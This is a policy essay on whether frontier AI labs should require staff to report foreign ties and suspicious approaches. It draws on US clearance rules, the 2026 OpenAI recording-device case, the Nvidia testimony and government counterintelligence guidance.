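# Whether frontier AI labs should require employees to report foreign and suspicious contacts

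## What a contact-reporting duty is and what a clearance adds to it

A contact-reporting duty requires an employee to tell the employer about specified contacts, ties or approaches. In the United States, the best-known duties apply to people with a security clearance, which is a government decision that a person may have access to classified information. Clearance holders must report, for example, when they have a close relationship with a foreign citizen or when someone tries to get secrets out of them. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, own technology that foreign governments want, but most of their employees have no clearance and fall outside these rules. A lab that wanted the same reports would have to base the duty on its employment terms, ordinary law and the trust of its staff.

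Labs already watch for insiders, meaning people with authorized access who could misuse it, knowingly or not. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff, and that the company runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Monitoring can detect activity on the company's systems and premises, but it will usually miss a stranger at a conference who asks about a training run, or an old classmate who has taken a job with a foreign ministry, unless the employee mentions it. A contact-reporting duty is meant to bring such contacts to the lab's attention.

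### Ties, approaches and outside work

A duty to report contacts can cover several different things. One is foreign ties, such as having parents who live in Chengdu or being engaged to a French citizen. These ties need not be suspicious. The employer asks about them because a foreign intelligence service could use the relationship to put pressure on the employee.

A duty to report suspicious approaches depends instead on what the contact does. If a caller who claims to be a market analyst offers a researcher a large fee to explain how the lab filters its training data, the researcher would have to report the call whatever the caller's nationality. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2021), which oversees security at private defense contractors, gives as examples a business contact who wants information outside the scope of a contract, and a personal contact who asks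 about coworkers or job duties or wants the employee to break company policy.

Disclosure of outside jobs and money addresses a different concern, divided loyalty, which a consulting arrangement with a nearby company can raise as easily as one with a company abroad. In the guidelines for judging clearance cases, the U.S. Army's *Outside Activities* is a separate heading from foreign influence.

All of these can apply to one person. Shapour Moinian, a former Army helicopter pilot, was working for a defense contractor on military aviation projects when someone in China, claiming to be from a technical recruiting company, offered him consulting work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Military Pilot Sentenced for Acting as Paid Agent* describes a March 2017 meeting in Hong Kong at which he agreed to supply aircraft information and took roughly $7,000 to $10,000 in cash, followed by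 more meetings and by payments through his stepdaughter's South Korean bank account. A rule on suspicious approaches could have applied at the first message. A rule on foreign ties would have applied only once the contact continued, and a rule on outside income only once he took the work.

The choice among these demands also determines which employees have to report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. In its first week, a rule on foreign ties would draw reports from a large part of a lab's research staff, nearly all of them about family and friends. A rule on suspicious approaches would draw far fewer reports, and only from employees who had been approached.

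### The two government rules

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (SEAD 3, 2016), in force since June 2017, sets the reporting rule for individuals. It applies to everyone, including contractors, who has access to classified information or holds a government post designated as sensitive. They must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity. They must also report any continuing association with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy, and any contact with a foreign national that involves an exchange of personal information. Casual public contact is exempt, and after the first report they must send an update only if the relationship changes significantly. Reports go to the agency that sponsors the clearance, which must analyze them for threats to national security.

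SEAD 3 requires more reporting as access rises. Clearance holders at every level must report attempts at elicitation, blackmail or coercion, and submit private foreign travel plans for approval. Those with Top Secret access must also report foreign bank accounts, foreign property, direct involvement in a foreign business and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more. Holders at every level must also report other holders who show signs such as unexplained affluence or an unwillingness to follow security rules.

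Companies that do classified work come under a second rule, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), part 117 of title 32 of the federal regulations. The government added the manual to the regulations through a rule in the Federal Register (2020), which applied SEAD 3 to all cleared contractor personnel. A cleared engineer at a defense contractor therefore has a personal duty to report, and so does the employer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting requirements*, the company must report efforts by any individual, "regardless of nationality", to gain unauthorized access to classified information or to elicit information from a cleared employee. It must also report any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be trying to exploit the employee. The employee tells the company's facility security officer, and the company tells the government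 agency that supervises its security. The company must report possible espionage in writing to the nearest FBI field office and send a copy to the supervising agency.

Whether a contact must be reported under the foreign-contact rule in SEAD 3 depends on the relationship and the other person's citizenship, while under the suspicious-contact rule in the NISPOM it depends on what the other person does. A lab could adopt the NISPOM rule without asking anyone about their relatives, but it would have to replace "classified information" with its own list, since most of what it guards is not classified.

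Some employers already extend parts of this scheme to people without clearances. Sandia (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, keeps a single list of reportable events for its whole workforce and marks the items that apply only to clearance holders and applicants. The usual deadline is two working days. The list has separate entries for enduring relationships with foreign nationals, requests that could be attempts at elicitation, and jobs or grants sponsored by China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Sandia is a useful precedent for the form of such a list, but people who join a software company, unlike those who join a weapons laboratory, generally don't expect such reporting duties.

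### What a clearance adds

A lab could copy either government rule into its staff handbook, but the rule would lose most of its force, which comes from the clearance and the government that issued it.

First, a lab without the clearance system has a weaker sanction for failing to report. A clearance holder who fails to report can lose the clearance, and with it any job that requires one. Agencies also pass adverse information to other agencies that have a direct interest in the person. A lab can cut off access to its own systems and dismiss the employee, but other labs remain free to hire them.

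Government investigators also check what clearance applicants report. Applicants first fill out a long form, the *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016), from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency. OPM warns them that investigators may confirm their answers, interview them, compare the form with earlier ones, and run federal records checks on their spouses, cohabitants and immediate family. After granting a clearance, the government may put the holder under continuous evaluation.

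Commercial background checks are much less thorough. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says they typically cover only criminal records and past employment, and cannot identify troubling foreign intelligence contacts or a financial weakness that a blackmailer could use. This is the judgment of security specialists, some of whom work for firms that sell security services to labs, and it is not backed by a measured comparison. The gap is hard to doubt, though. If an employee reports that a new friend sells software, a lab has few ways to find out whether that is true. California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, also requires employers that commission certain outside background reports to disclose the inquiry and offer the subject a copy, which Just Security describes as a hurdle for counterintelligence checks.

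Federal help could narrow this gap. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting." The memorandum does not require agencies to vet anyone in particular, and vetting alone would not require an employee to report a contact afterwards.

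A clearance also adds criminal liability. Anyone who knowingly falsifies or conceals a material fact on the clearance form commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. In July 2017 and again in March 2020, Moinian falsely denied on the form that he had close or continuing contacts with foreign nationals and that any foreign national had offered him a job. He later admitted the lies in a plea agreement, and a federal court sentenced him to 20 months for them and for acting as a paid agent of China. The threat of prosecution did not get him to report anything during more than two years of paid meetings, but his answers gave prosecutors clear false statements to charge. The statute covers statements made to the federal government, so an employee who lies on a lab's own form would ordinarily face consequences only from the employer.

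A clearance holder has also agreed to all this in advance. Filling in the form is voluntary, though an applicant who refuses goes without the clearance. Those who go ahead sign a release that lets investigators gather information about their activities, both then and later. A lab can ask new recruits to agree to a similar clause, but its existing staff joined on other terms, and the duty would change a job they already have.

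The clearance system also restrains the people who run it. Contractors may not file adverse reports on employees based on rumor or innuendo, but case law cited in the Code of Federal Regulations shields them from defamation claims over the reports that the rule requires. OPM promises applicants a chance to explain or refute information before an unfavorable decision becomes final, and the Privacy Act governs the files. A lab that started collecting contact reports would have none of these limits or protections, and would have to decide for itself who reads the reports, how long to keep them and what an employee may contest.

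### What a lab protects, and from whom

A lab most wants to protect its model weights and its algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building or training models. Weights are stored in very large files, so a lab can limit who has access to them and log every attempt. But a researcher can remember a training method and describe it to someone over dinner without leaving any record in the lab's logs.

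If weights are at risk, the security team can use a contact report to decide whose access records to examine more closely. If a method is at risk, the theft may happen in the conversation itself, and the employee's account may be the only record of it.

How useful a report is also depends on the employee. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) collects official US definitions of insider risk. They cover harm that a person does "wittingly or unwittingly", including through carelessness, so they apply to people in very different situations.

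An employee who has agreed to help an outsider, as Moinian did, has a strong reason to hide it and is unlikely to report the contact even when required to. But if the lab learns of the contact some other way, it can act on the employee's failure to report. The same is true of someone who was working for an outsider before being hired. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing, which Constantin quotes, that people using false identities have sought jobs there and that it expects more to try.

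The filing also warns that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. A coerced employee may badly want to tell someone, particularly if the pressure is on family abroad. Reporting would be a way to ask for help, but whether they do it probably depends on whether they expect to be protected or to be removed from their project.

Careless employees do not know that they have anything to report. DCSA cautions that elicitation can be subtle and that requests from personal contacts can seem harmless, so without training, these employees will report little even if a rule requires it. An employee who was approached and turned the offer down has done nothing wrong and has the most to report. The lab can learn from their report who is asking and what they want, and can warn colleagues who may have received the same message.

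### Four positions

There are four main positions on contact reporting at frontier labs. Supporters of a general duty would require every employee to report, arguing that an outsider will go through whoever is easiest to reach. Supporters of a tiered duty would require reports only from staff with specified sensitive access, or require more from them than from other staff, much as SEAD 3 requires more from people with Top Secret access. Under voluntary reporting, a lab asks its staff to report and helps them do it, but punishes nobody for not reporting. Others would have a lab collect no contact reports and focus on controlling access to the weights and secrets.

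## The spying cases of 2026 and the dispute over warnings about AI staff

Two cases in late 2026 made foreign contacts a public issue for American technology companies. Federal prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that he had never reported a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman. Supporters of a contact-reporting duty can cite both cases, though no court has yet tested the allegations in the first, and the second did not happen at a frontier lab.

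### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked as an engineer at Meta and then at a start-up, according to Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026). Prosecutors say the device was found on September 30 in a USB port on a television at OpenAI's San Francisco offices. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reproduces a frame of surveillance video, dated October 5, that shows a man looking behind the television. Investigators identify him as Alfozan. Authorities also say he used his wife's account with an AI chatbot to research how to build a continuous recorder with live listening and an encrypted memory card. OpenAI fired him on October 9, and the FBI arrested him the same day.

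Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to B.T.'s *Mand mistænkt for at ville aflytte OpenAI skal forblive anholdt* (2026), a Danish news report. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or with acting for a foreign government.

The most serious evidence so far is a set of recordings. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarizes CNBC coverage, says prosecutors found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Dozens were of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September 2026, and prosecutors say many of those include discussions of what "may be trade secrets." The defense says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an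 unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Both sides could be right, since a recording can contain a trade secret without showing why someone made it or whether anyone else heard it.

Most public information about Alfozan's Saudi ties comes from the argument over bail, which concerns whether he will flee rather than whether he spied. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), relaying a report by WIRED, describes a court filing about frequent WhatsApp messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. Prosecutors allege that the royal, whom they did not name, was recruiting him to work on a forthcoming AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026, the royal allegedly wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan allegedly answered "100", which prosecutors read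 as agreement.

He had also planned to fly to Riyadh with his wife and son on October 12, on a one-way ticket. His family left without him after his arrest, and prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought their business-class tickets, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His lawyer said that the one-way ticket was "prepaid" and that the arrest came as a surprise (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

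Federal magistrate judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held on October 19, finding a "significant" risk that he would not return to court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his entire bail, and Tse compared the offer to a blank check. A defense lawyer replied that Alfozan was an immigrant with a green card who wanted to stay and would be a citizen within weeks. 凤凰网's *美法官裁定OpenAI窃听案嫌犯阿尔福赞存在潜逃风险不得保释* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes that exchange.

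On November 24 Tse reversed himself. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, adding that the government "doesn't have that." He released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and an order not to leave Northern California. Alfozan must put up half of the bond and three longtime friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, arguing that his communications with Saudi officials still gave him a reason to leave. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave December 3 as the hearing date for that request. Jury selection is due to begin on January 20, 2027.

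Some reporting rules fit these alleged facts better than others. CNBC described Alfozan as a venture partner in a Saudi venture capital firm that lists a Saudi prince as a fellow partner. A rule on outside work would have covered that role. The WhatsApp messages would probably have come under a foreign-contact rule like the one in SEAD 3, because they continued for months and dealt with his personal plans. A rule limited to suspicious approaches might well have missed them. Many AI researchers get job offers from abroad, and in the messages prosecutors have quoted, the royal talks about a job and does not ask for anything that belongs to OpenAI.

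A report about either tie might have led OpenAI to ask questions before September, but it would not have told the company that he planned to record anyone. Even prosecutors, who have his messages and computer files, have not charged him with working for Saudi Arabia. The case began with the discovery of a physical device. Researchers interviewed in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. That conclusion favors restricting access over collecting reports of contacts, although access to a conversation in a meeting room is much harder to restrict than access to a file.

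### The Nvidia case

Nvidia makes the chips on which labs train their models, but it is not a frontier lab and does not hold the labs' weights or training methods as part of its business. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before senators on December 3. *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that senators asked him why a Chinese businesswoman's close access to him had not raised alarms. Huang said that he had never reported the affair, and that officials had never warned him she might have ties to Chinese intelligence. Those ties are only suspected, and the claim that officials never warned him rests on his own account.

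If Huang saw nothing suspicious, a rule on suspicious contacts would not have required him to report anything. A rule on foreign ties, like the one in SEAD 3, would have required a report anyway. This is the best argument for asking about ties, because the person in the relationship is often badly placed to judge it, and the government may hold information that would change their mind. But the argument holds only if someone with that information sees the report. A company's own security team might have received a report about the relationship and learned nothing from it.

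The case also raises the question of who should receive reports from senior executives. The careers of a company's security staff depend on its chief executive, so a duty that covered senior executives would need another recipient, such as a committee of the board. A tiered duty would also have to define access carefully. If it counted only people who can copy model weights or read training code, it could leave out an executive who never handles either but knows the company's plans and can overrule its security decisions.

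### What labs are known to do

No frontier lab appears to have published a rule requiring staff to report foreign or suspicious contacts. A lab may have one in a confidential handbook, but outsiders cannot compare it with SEAD 3 or Sandia's published list. The measures that labs have disclosed or reporters have described mostly concern buildings, hiring and monitoring.

OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Constantin, summarizing a Financial Times investigation, writes that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in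 a building closed to other employees, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited internal-risk staff from the intelligence community and set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA.

A lab can use these measures to learn who entered a room, but not whom its employees met outside work. The hiring still matters for contact reporting, because people who have worked at the CIA or the FBI have lived under reporting rules and know what a useful report contains. A lab that employs them has somebody competent to receive reports, which is a large part of what a company without a clearance system lacks. However, staff may not want to talk to a former intelligence officer about their relatives.

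Anthropic's securities filing is the nearest thing to a formal statement by a lab about the threat. Its warning about job applicants with false identities describes something that has happened, while its warning about pressure on staff describes only a possibility. Companies list possible harms in such filings partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the second warning is weak evidence that anyone has yet pressured an employee. But it is more relevant to contact reporting, because vetting applicants can help detect false identities but can't stop someone from threatening an employee two years after they are hired.

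The wider claim that spies now target technology companies as they target governments comes partly from people who sell protection. The chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about state-backed threats, told the Financial Times that big technology companies are targeted "in the same way" as countries. He may be right, and he sees more attempts than most people do, but he also has a financial interest in customers believing him.

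### The dispute over warnings

The argument over whether to suspect AI staff began well before these cases. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's team for controlling very capable AI, gave the best-known account of it in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. After a security incident some weeks later, he sent the memo to members of the board. He said human resources then gave him a formal warning, and that someone in the department told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

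OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a planning document with three outside researchers, though he had first removed what he considered sensitive. He also said the company told him that it fired him instead of warning him because of the security memo. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. He is the only source for the remark about racism.

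Aschenbrenner made the general case for tighter lab security in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets with almost no background checks or internal barriers, that researchers discussed their work at parties in San Francisco, and that a Chinese lab could hire any of them to get the secrets they knew. His remedies included security clearances, severe vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom for staff to leave. A duty to report contacts is mild by comparison. He argued mostly from what a capable state could do and how little would stop it, and he gave few examples of a state having done it to a lab.

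Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government on AI risks, reached similar conclusions using a different method. The State Department commissioned Gladstone's 2024 report, *Defense in Depth*, but did not adopt its views. The report warned that labs' security was too weak to keep a determined state from stealing their models, and it drew on interviews with people in government and at the labs, many of whom it did not name. A second report in 2025, *America's Superintelligence Project*, extended the warning to data centers. Anonymous interviews are often the only way to learn about poor security inside a company that forbids its staff to discuss it, but readers can't tell whether the people interviewed saw separate problems or had all heard about the same one.

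Critics first object that the public evidence is thin. One public incident was less alarming than the warnings suggest. The New York Times reported that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details from employees' discussions, but did not get into the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known tie to a foreign government. Supporters of the warnings can reply that a skilled intelligence service would leave less evidence for reporters to find, and that a jury did convict Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. His conviction shows that the threat is real, but neither one conviction nor a lack of public cases can establish how common it is.

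Officials have sometimes gone beyond what they can prove. When the Justice Department announced the Alfozan arrest, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it underscored why winning the "global super intelligence race" was a national security matter. Craig Missakian, the US attorney, spoke of prosecuting "those who seek to steal our technology, as alleged in the complaint." Six weeks later, the judge who had read the government's evidence on detention said the government had no spy story. The trial may yet produce one, but for now the case is stronger evidence that someone could hide a recorder in a lab's executive conference room than that a foreign state put it there.

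Critics also object that the warnings single out certain groups. Some call warnings about seduction sexist because they cast suspicion on women merely for dating an engineer. Others call warnings about China hostile to Chinese and other foreign-born employees, who make up much of the research staff at American labs. The Justice Department faced a similar complaint about the China Initiative, a program of prosecutions for economic espionage and related offenses that it ended in 2022. Matthew Olsen, who then led the department's national security division, said the program had fed a perception that the department applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China. He also said he believed real security concerns had driven the cases.

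That kind of harm matters especially for a contact-reporting duty, because it depends on employees choosing to speak. A researcher from Shanghai who thinks the security team already suspects her has a reason to keep quiet when a stranger offers her money for information. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, an employee who fears being called a racist also has a reason to keep quiet. A rule based on what the person making the approach does, whatever their nationality, would give both employees less reason to hesitate.

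## The case for requiring all employees to report

A general reporting requirement would cover every employee at a lab, from the researchers who train its models to the assistants who manage executives' calendars. The argument for it has four premises. First, foreign states are trying to recruit lab staff. Second, a lab learns little from one approach, but can learn from several approaches to different employees who is behind them and what they want. Third, employees report too few approaches when reporting is optional. Fourth, a rule that covers everyone implies no suspicion of anyone and gives an employee who is approached an easy way to refuse. A lab could accept the first two premises and still prefer voluntary reporting, so the case for a requirement depends mostly on the last two.

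### Whether states target lab staff

On June 3, 2026, the FBI and the security services of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned about Chinese military intelligence. MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) describes officers who pose online as recruiters and consultants for fake companies outside China. Their targets include government and military personnel and "anyone with access to classified or privileged information", according to Insurance Journal's *LinkedIn China Spying Threat Prompts Warning From US, Allies* (2026). That description fits lab researchers, even those who have never held a clearance.

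The FBI has since seized 13 websites of fake consulting firms, which the Justice Department linked to suspected Chinese agents. The operators used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, and offered applicants money for reports and "non-public" information, according to Mondaq. Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, described the usual sequence in a video for companies. Recruiters may begin with a harmless paid task, such as a research paper, and later ask for proprietary information, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*. Rozhavsky said they want source code and research data, among other things.

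Most of this evidence concerns people outside the labs, though. The fake job advertisements in the June warning were for foreign policy and defense analysts, and the seized websites sought people with clearances. Markovic (2026), in *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*, reported a case closer to the labs, in which Chinese hackers posed as a former White House official and an economist to get into the cloud accounts of US experts on AI policy. But policy experts do not usually have access to model weights or training methods.

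The FBI has warned Silicon Valley for years about pressure on employees. Boing Boing's *FBI to Silicon Valley firms* (2021) relays an agent's account of Chinese officials threatening to cut off dialysis for an employee's mother in China unless he cooperated. Frontier labs can reasonably expect similar attempts because they now own some of the most valuable technology in the world. How often such attempts happen is unknown, but a lab that collected reports would begin to find out.

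A harder objection is that some people who collect technology for foreign states are difficult to recognize. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) warns companies about "non-traditional collectors", such as academics and business people who gather technology that helps a foreign government without taking orders, training or pay from its spies. They may not know they are helping, and some are US citizens. A rule on foreign contacts would miss the citizens, and a rule on suspicious approaches would miss anyone whose questions sound like ordinary professional curiosity.

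### What several reports can show

An email that offers $500 for a short paper on training costs could come from a real consultancy. If four people on the same team receive one within a month and report it, the lab learns that someone is interested in that team, and it may be able to tell from the questions which method the sender wants to learn about.

A lab's chance of noticing a pattern of approaches to its employees depends heavily on how many of them report. Suppose an outsider approaches n employees, and each reports with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the lab gets at least two reports, the fewest that could reveal a pattern, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. With five employees and a reporting rate of 10 percent, the chance is about 8 percent. If a reporting requirement raised the rate to 50 percent, the chance would be about 81 percent. With 20 employees,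 it would already be about 61 percent at the lower rate. These rates are only illustrative, but they suggest that a requirement would help most against small campaigns, since the lab would probably notice a large one anyway.

Even a single report can be useful if someone follows it up. A staffer on the House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party told his supervisors about an email offering him $10,000 to discuss US policy or trade. *Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, says the committee authorized him to keep writing back so that it could study the sender's methods. The sender claimed to work for a Hong Kong firm called Nimbus Hub Strategic Consulting, a name that other recipients could then look for.

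The tools that make these approaches easy also make them harder to connect to each other. A recruiter who can generate a new company and a new face for each target never has to reuse a name, so the lab would have to compare what the senders asked for. A careful intelligence service could also approach one person at each of five labs, and no lab would see more than one report unless the labs shared them.

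Someone also has to act on the reports. A lab can warn its own staff, but it usually needs the government to find out who is behind a shell company. Lucas (2026), in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*, reported that the FBI's counterintelligence units had lost staff as the administration shifted its attention to violent crime and immigration. If the FBI has no time to look into a report, the lab may be unable to check the names in it.

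The argument that reports reveal patterns is also much stronger for approaches than for family ties. A lab that received a hundred reports about parents in China would learn little beyond where its employees come from, which it mostly knows already.

### Silence when reporting is optional

An employee who reports an approach spends time doing so, may have to describe a private relationship, and may worry about being removed from a project. Most of the benefit goes to the lab and to colleagues. If reporting is optional, employees can easily put it off, especially when the approach was probably harmless. A requirement gives them a reason to report anyway, because not reporting also carries a risk.

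Companies face much the same incentives to stay quiet, as Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. Lyons co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities counter economic espionage. In his *Written Testimony*, Lyons (2026) argued that a company that reports a theft must help with a long investigation, may face retaliation in China and receives nothing from any fine. He concluded that most economic espionage goes unreported, but gave no count to support this. An engineer's reasons for staying quiet may also differ from a company's.

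Lyons's remedy also relies on incentives rather than a duty to report. He would give companies a share of the money recovered and offer individuals cash or immigration benefits for coming forward. If people stay silent because reporting would do them more harm than good, a lab could likewise make reporting quicker, safer or better rewarded before threatening anyone with dismissal.

A duty to report does even less for an employee who notices nothing wrong. Lesser (2026), an analyst at the think tank FDD, notes that Chinese operations can recruit people who believe they are dealing with a real consultant, and he calls awareness "one of the most potent defenses." Supporters of a duty could respond by proposing that employees report plain facts, such as an offer of money from an outside firm, which they can recognize even when they don't suspect a spy. Such a rule would bring in many reports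 of legitimate consulting offers, but it would not depend on each employee's judgment of who is suspicious.

### One rule for everyone

Requiring everyone to report the same things makes filing a report a routine part of the job, when it would look like an admission if only employees with something to worry about came forward. Supporters can contrast a general duty with measures that single out foreign staff. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models. The company cut off its own foreign employees along with its other users until the department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Just Security.

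But a rule that applies to everyone can still burden some people far more than others. Just Security cites a finding that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Under a rule on foreign ties, they would file far more reports than colleagues with few ties abroad. The claim that a general duty singles out no one is therefore much more convincing when the duty covers only approaches.

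The duty may also help employees who feel awkward about refusing a friendly stranger, because they can say, "I'd have to report this," and blame the rule. A recruiter who hears that has good reason to stop. Under a tiered duty, that reply would reveal that the employee has sensitive access. A general duty avoids this problem because everyone has to report.

*Scenarios and Mitigations* (2024), a booklet for technology companies, includes a story in which a reporting requirement might have mattered. It was published by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), the part of ODNI that advises on foreign spying. At a conference abroad, another delegate asks an employee increasingly probing questions about her firm's technology. Messages on a networking site follow, then offers of free travel, and over the next three years she steals dozens of confidential documents. She could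 have reported the questions, the messages or the offers before she had done anything wrong. The story is a composite of realistic situations, though, so it can't show that a duty to report would have stopped her.

A reporting rule meant to protect employees can also give recruiters leverage over them. An employee who writes one harmless paid paper and doesn't report it has broken the rule, and the recruiter can threaten to tell the lab. A lab could reduce this risk by promising not to punish late reports, but that promise would weaken the reason to report on time.

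Refusing does little to help someone whose mother's medical treatment depends on complying. Lyons would let a Chinese researcher under such pressure report it, cooperate and receive protection instead of prosecution. A lab can promise that person a job and a lawyer, but only the government can grant a visa or promise not to prosecute.

### What US agencies ask of technology companies

US counterintelligence agencies' guidance for technology companies encourages reporting but does not ask companies to require it. NCSC's *Secure Innovation*, published in October 2024 for young technology companies and since archived, says it "should be easy and routine for employees to report concerns." It also says companies should handle those concerns sensitively and "without apportioning blame", and keep the people involved informed of what happens next.

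The accompanying booklet comes closest to asking for contact reports. Under the heading "Actions to consider", it advises companies to brief staff before they travel abroad and to ask them afterwards about anything suspicious or any sign that someone was targeting them. Its travel section tells companies to "encourage the reporting of any security incidents to security personnel or supervisors." Asking every traveler will probably produce more reports than waiting for volunteers, but the booklet sets no penalty for an employee who leaves something out. It also recommends extra training and support for people in higher-risk roles, which is closer to a tiered scheme than to a general duty.

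Other guidance covers what a company should do once it learns of a suspicious contact. In a July bulletin, NCSC (2024) tells firms that believe their personnel have been targeted to "contact your local FBI Field Office". After the website seizures, the FBI asked the public to report suspicious approaches. In the video, Rozhavsky offers companies the FBI's cooperation. The advice to train employees to "identify and report suspicious recruitment or consulting requests" comes from Steptoe's guidance to its clients.

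NCSC's *Resources*, the agency's index of guidance, lists bulletins for the space industry, universities and technology start-ups, but as of September 2026 it had nothing specific to AI labs. Supporters of a general duty to report therefore can't claim that the government has recommended one. They can fairly say that the agencies want the same information and have left each company to decide how to get it. Critics can reply that agencies with long experience of mandatory reporting chose a different tone when writing for private firms, although this may reflect the limits of their authority more than a judgment about what works.

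### Help with vetting under NSPM-11

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum of June 2026, is mainly about getting AI into the military and the intelligence agencies faster, but one paragraph deals with protecting the companies that build it. The memorandum's 120-day deadline for setting up partnerships with these companies passed in early October. The partnerships may include help with vetting, shared threat intelligence, joint testing through simulated attacks, joint security research, better protection for data centers, and technical support like that given to defense contractors.

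The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes all of this as an offer, and *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell, calls the effort voluntary. The memorandum places no duty on labs or their employees, and it does not say what the checks would cover or whether a lab would see the results. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive findings to itself and advise the lab only on whether to grant access.

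For contact reporting, the offer to share threat intelligence may matter more than the offer to help with vetting, because a lab could check the names in employees' reports against names the government already knows. That would answer much of the complaint that a lab cannot use the reports it collects. It would also make reports about employees' private lives more likely to reach the government, which some staff would accept at a defense contractor but not at a software company.

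### The letter from Grassley and Banks

On April 29, 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, and Jim Banks wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They asked each company nine questions and requested written answers by May 26. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reproduces the letter.

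In the letter, the senators first ask how the company vets staff, detects insider threats and monitors people with privileged access. They then ask which weaknesses the company thinks all frontier labs share, what labs should do about them, and whether the company can keep its model weights and "other sensitive insights" from Chinese actors. A company with a contact-reporting rule could mention it in any of these answers, but the senators do not ask whether the company has one.

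The senators next asked how many people can access the weights, how many Chinese nationals the company employs, how many of those can access the weights, and how these figures have changed. They also asked whether any roles are closed to Chinese nationals and what extra screening the most sensitive roles involve. This approach judges risk by an employee's nationality and access, whereas a general duty to report is based on what has happened to the employee. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* likewise described the letter as driven by concern over employees with ties to China.

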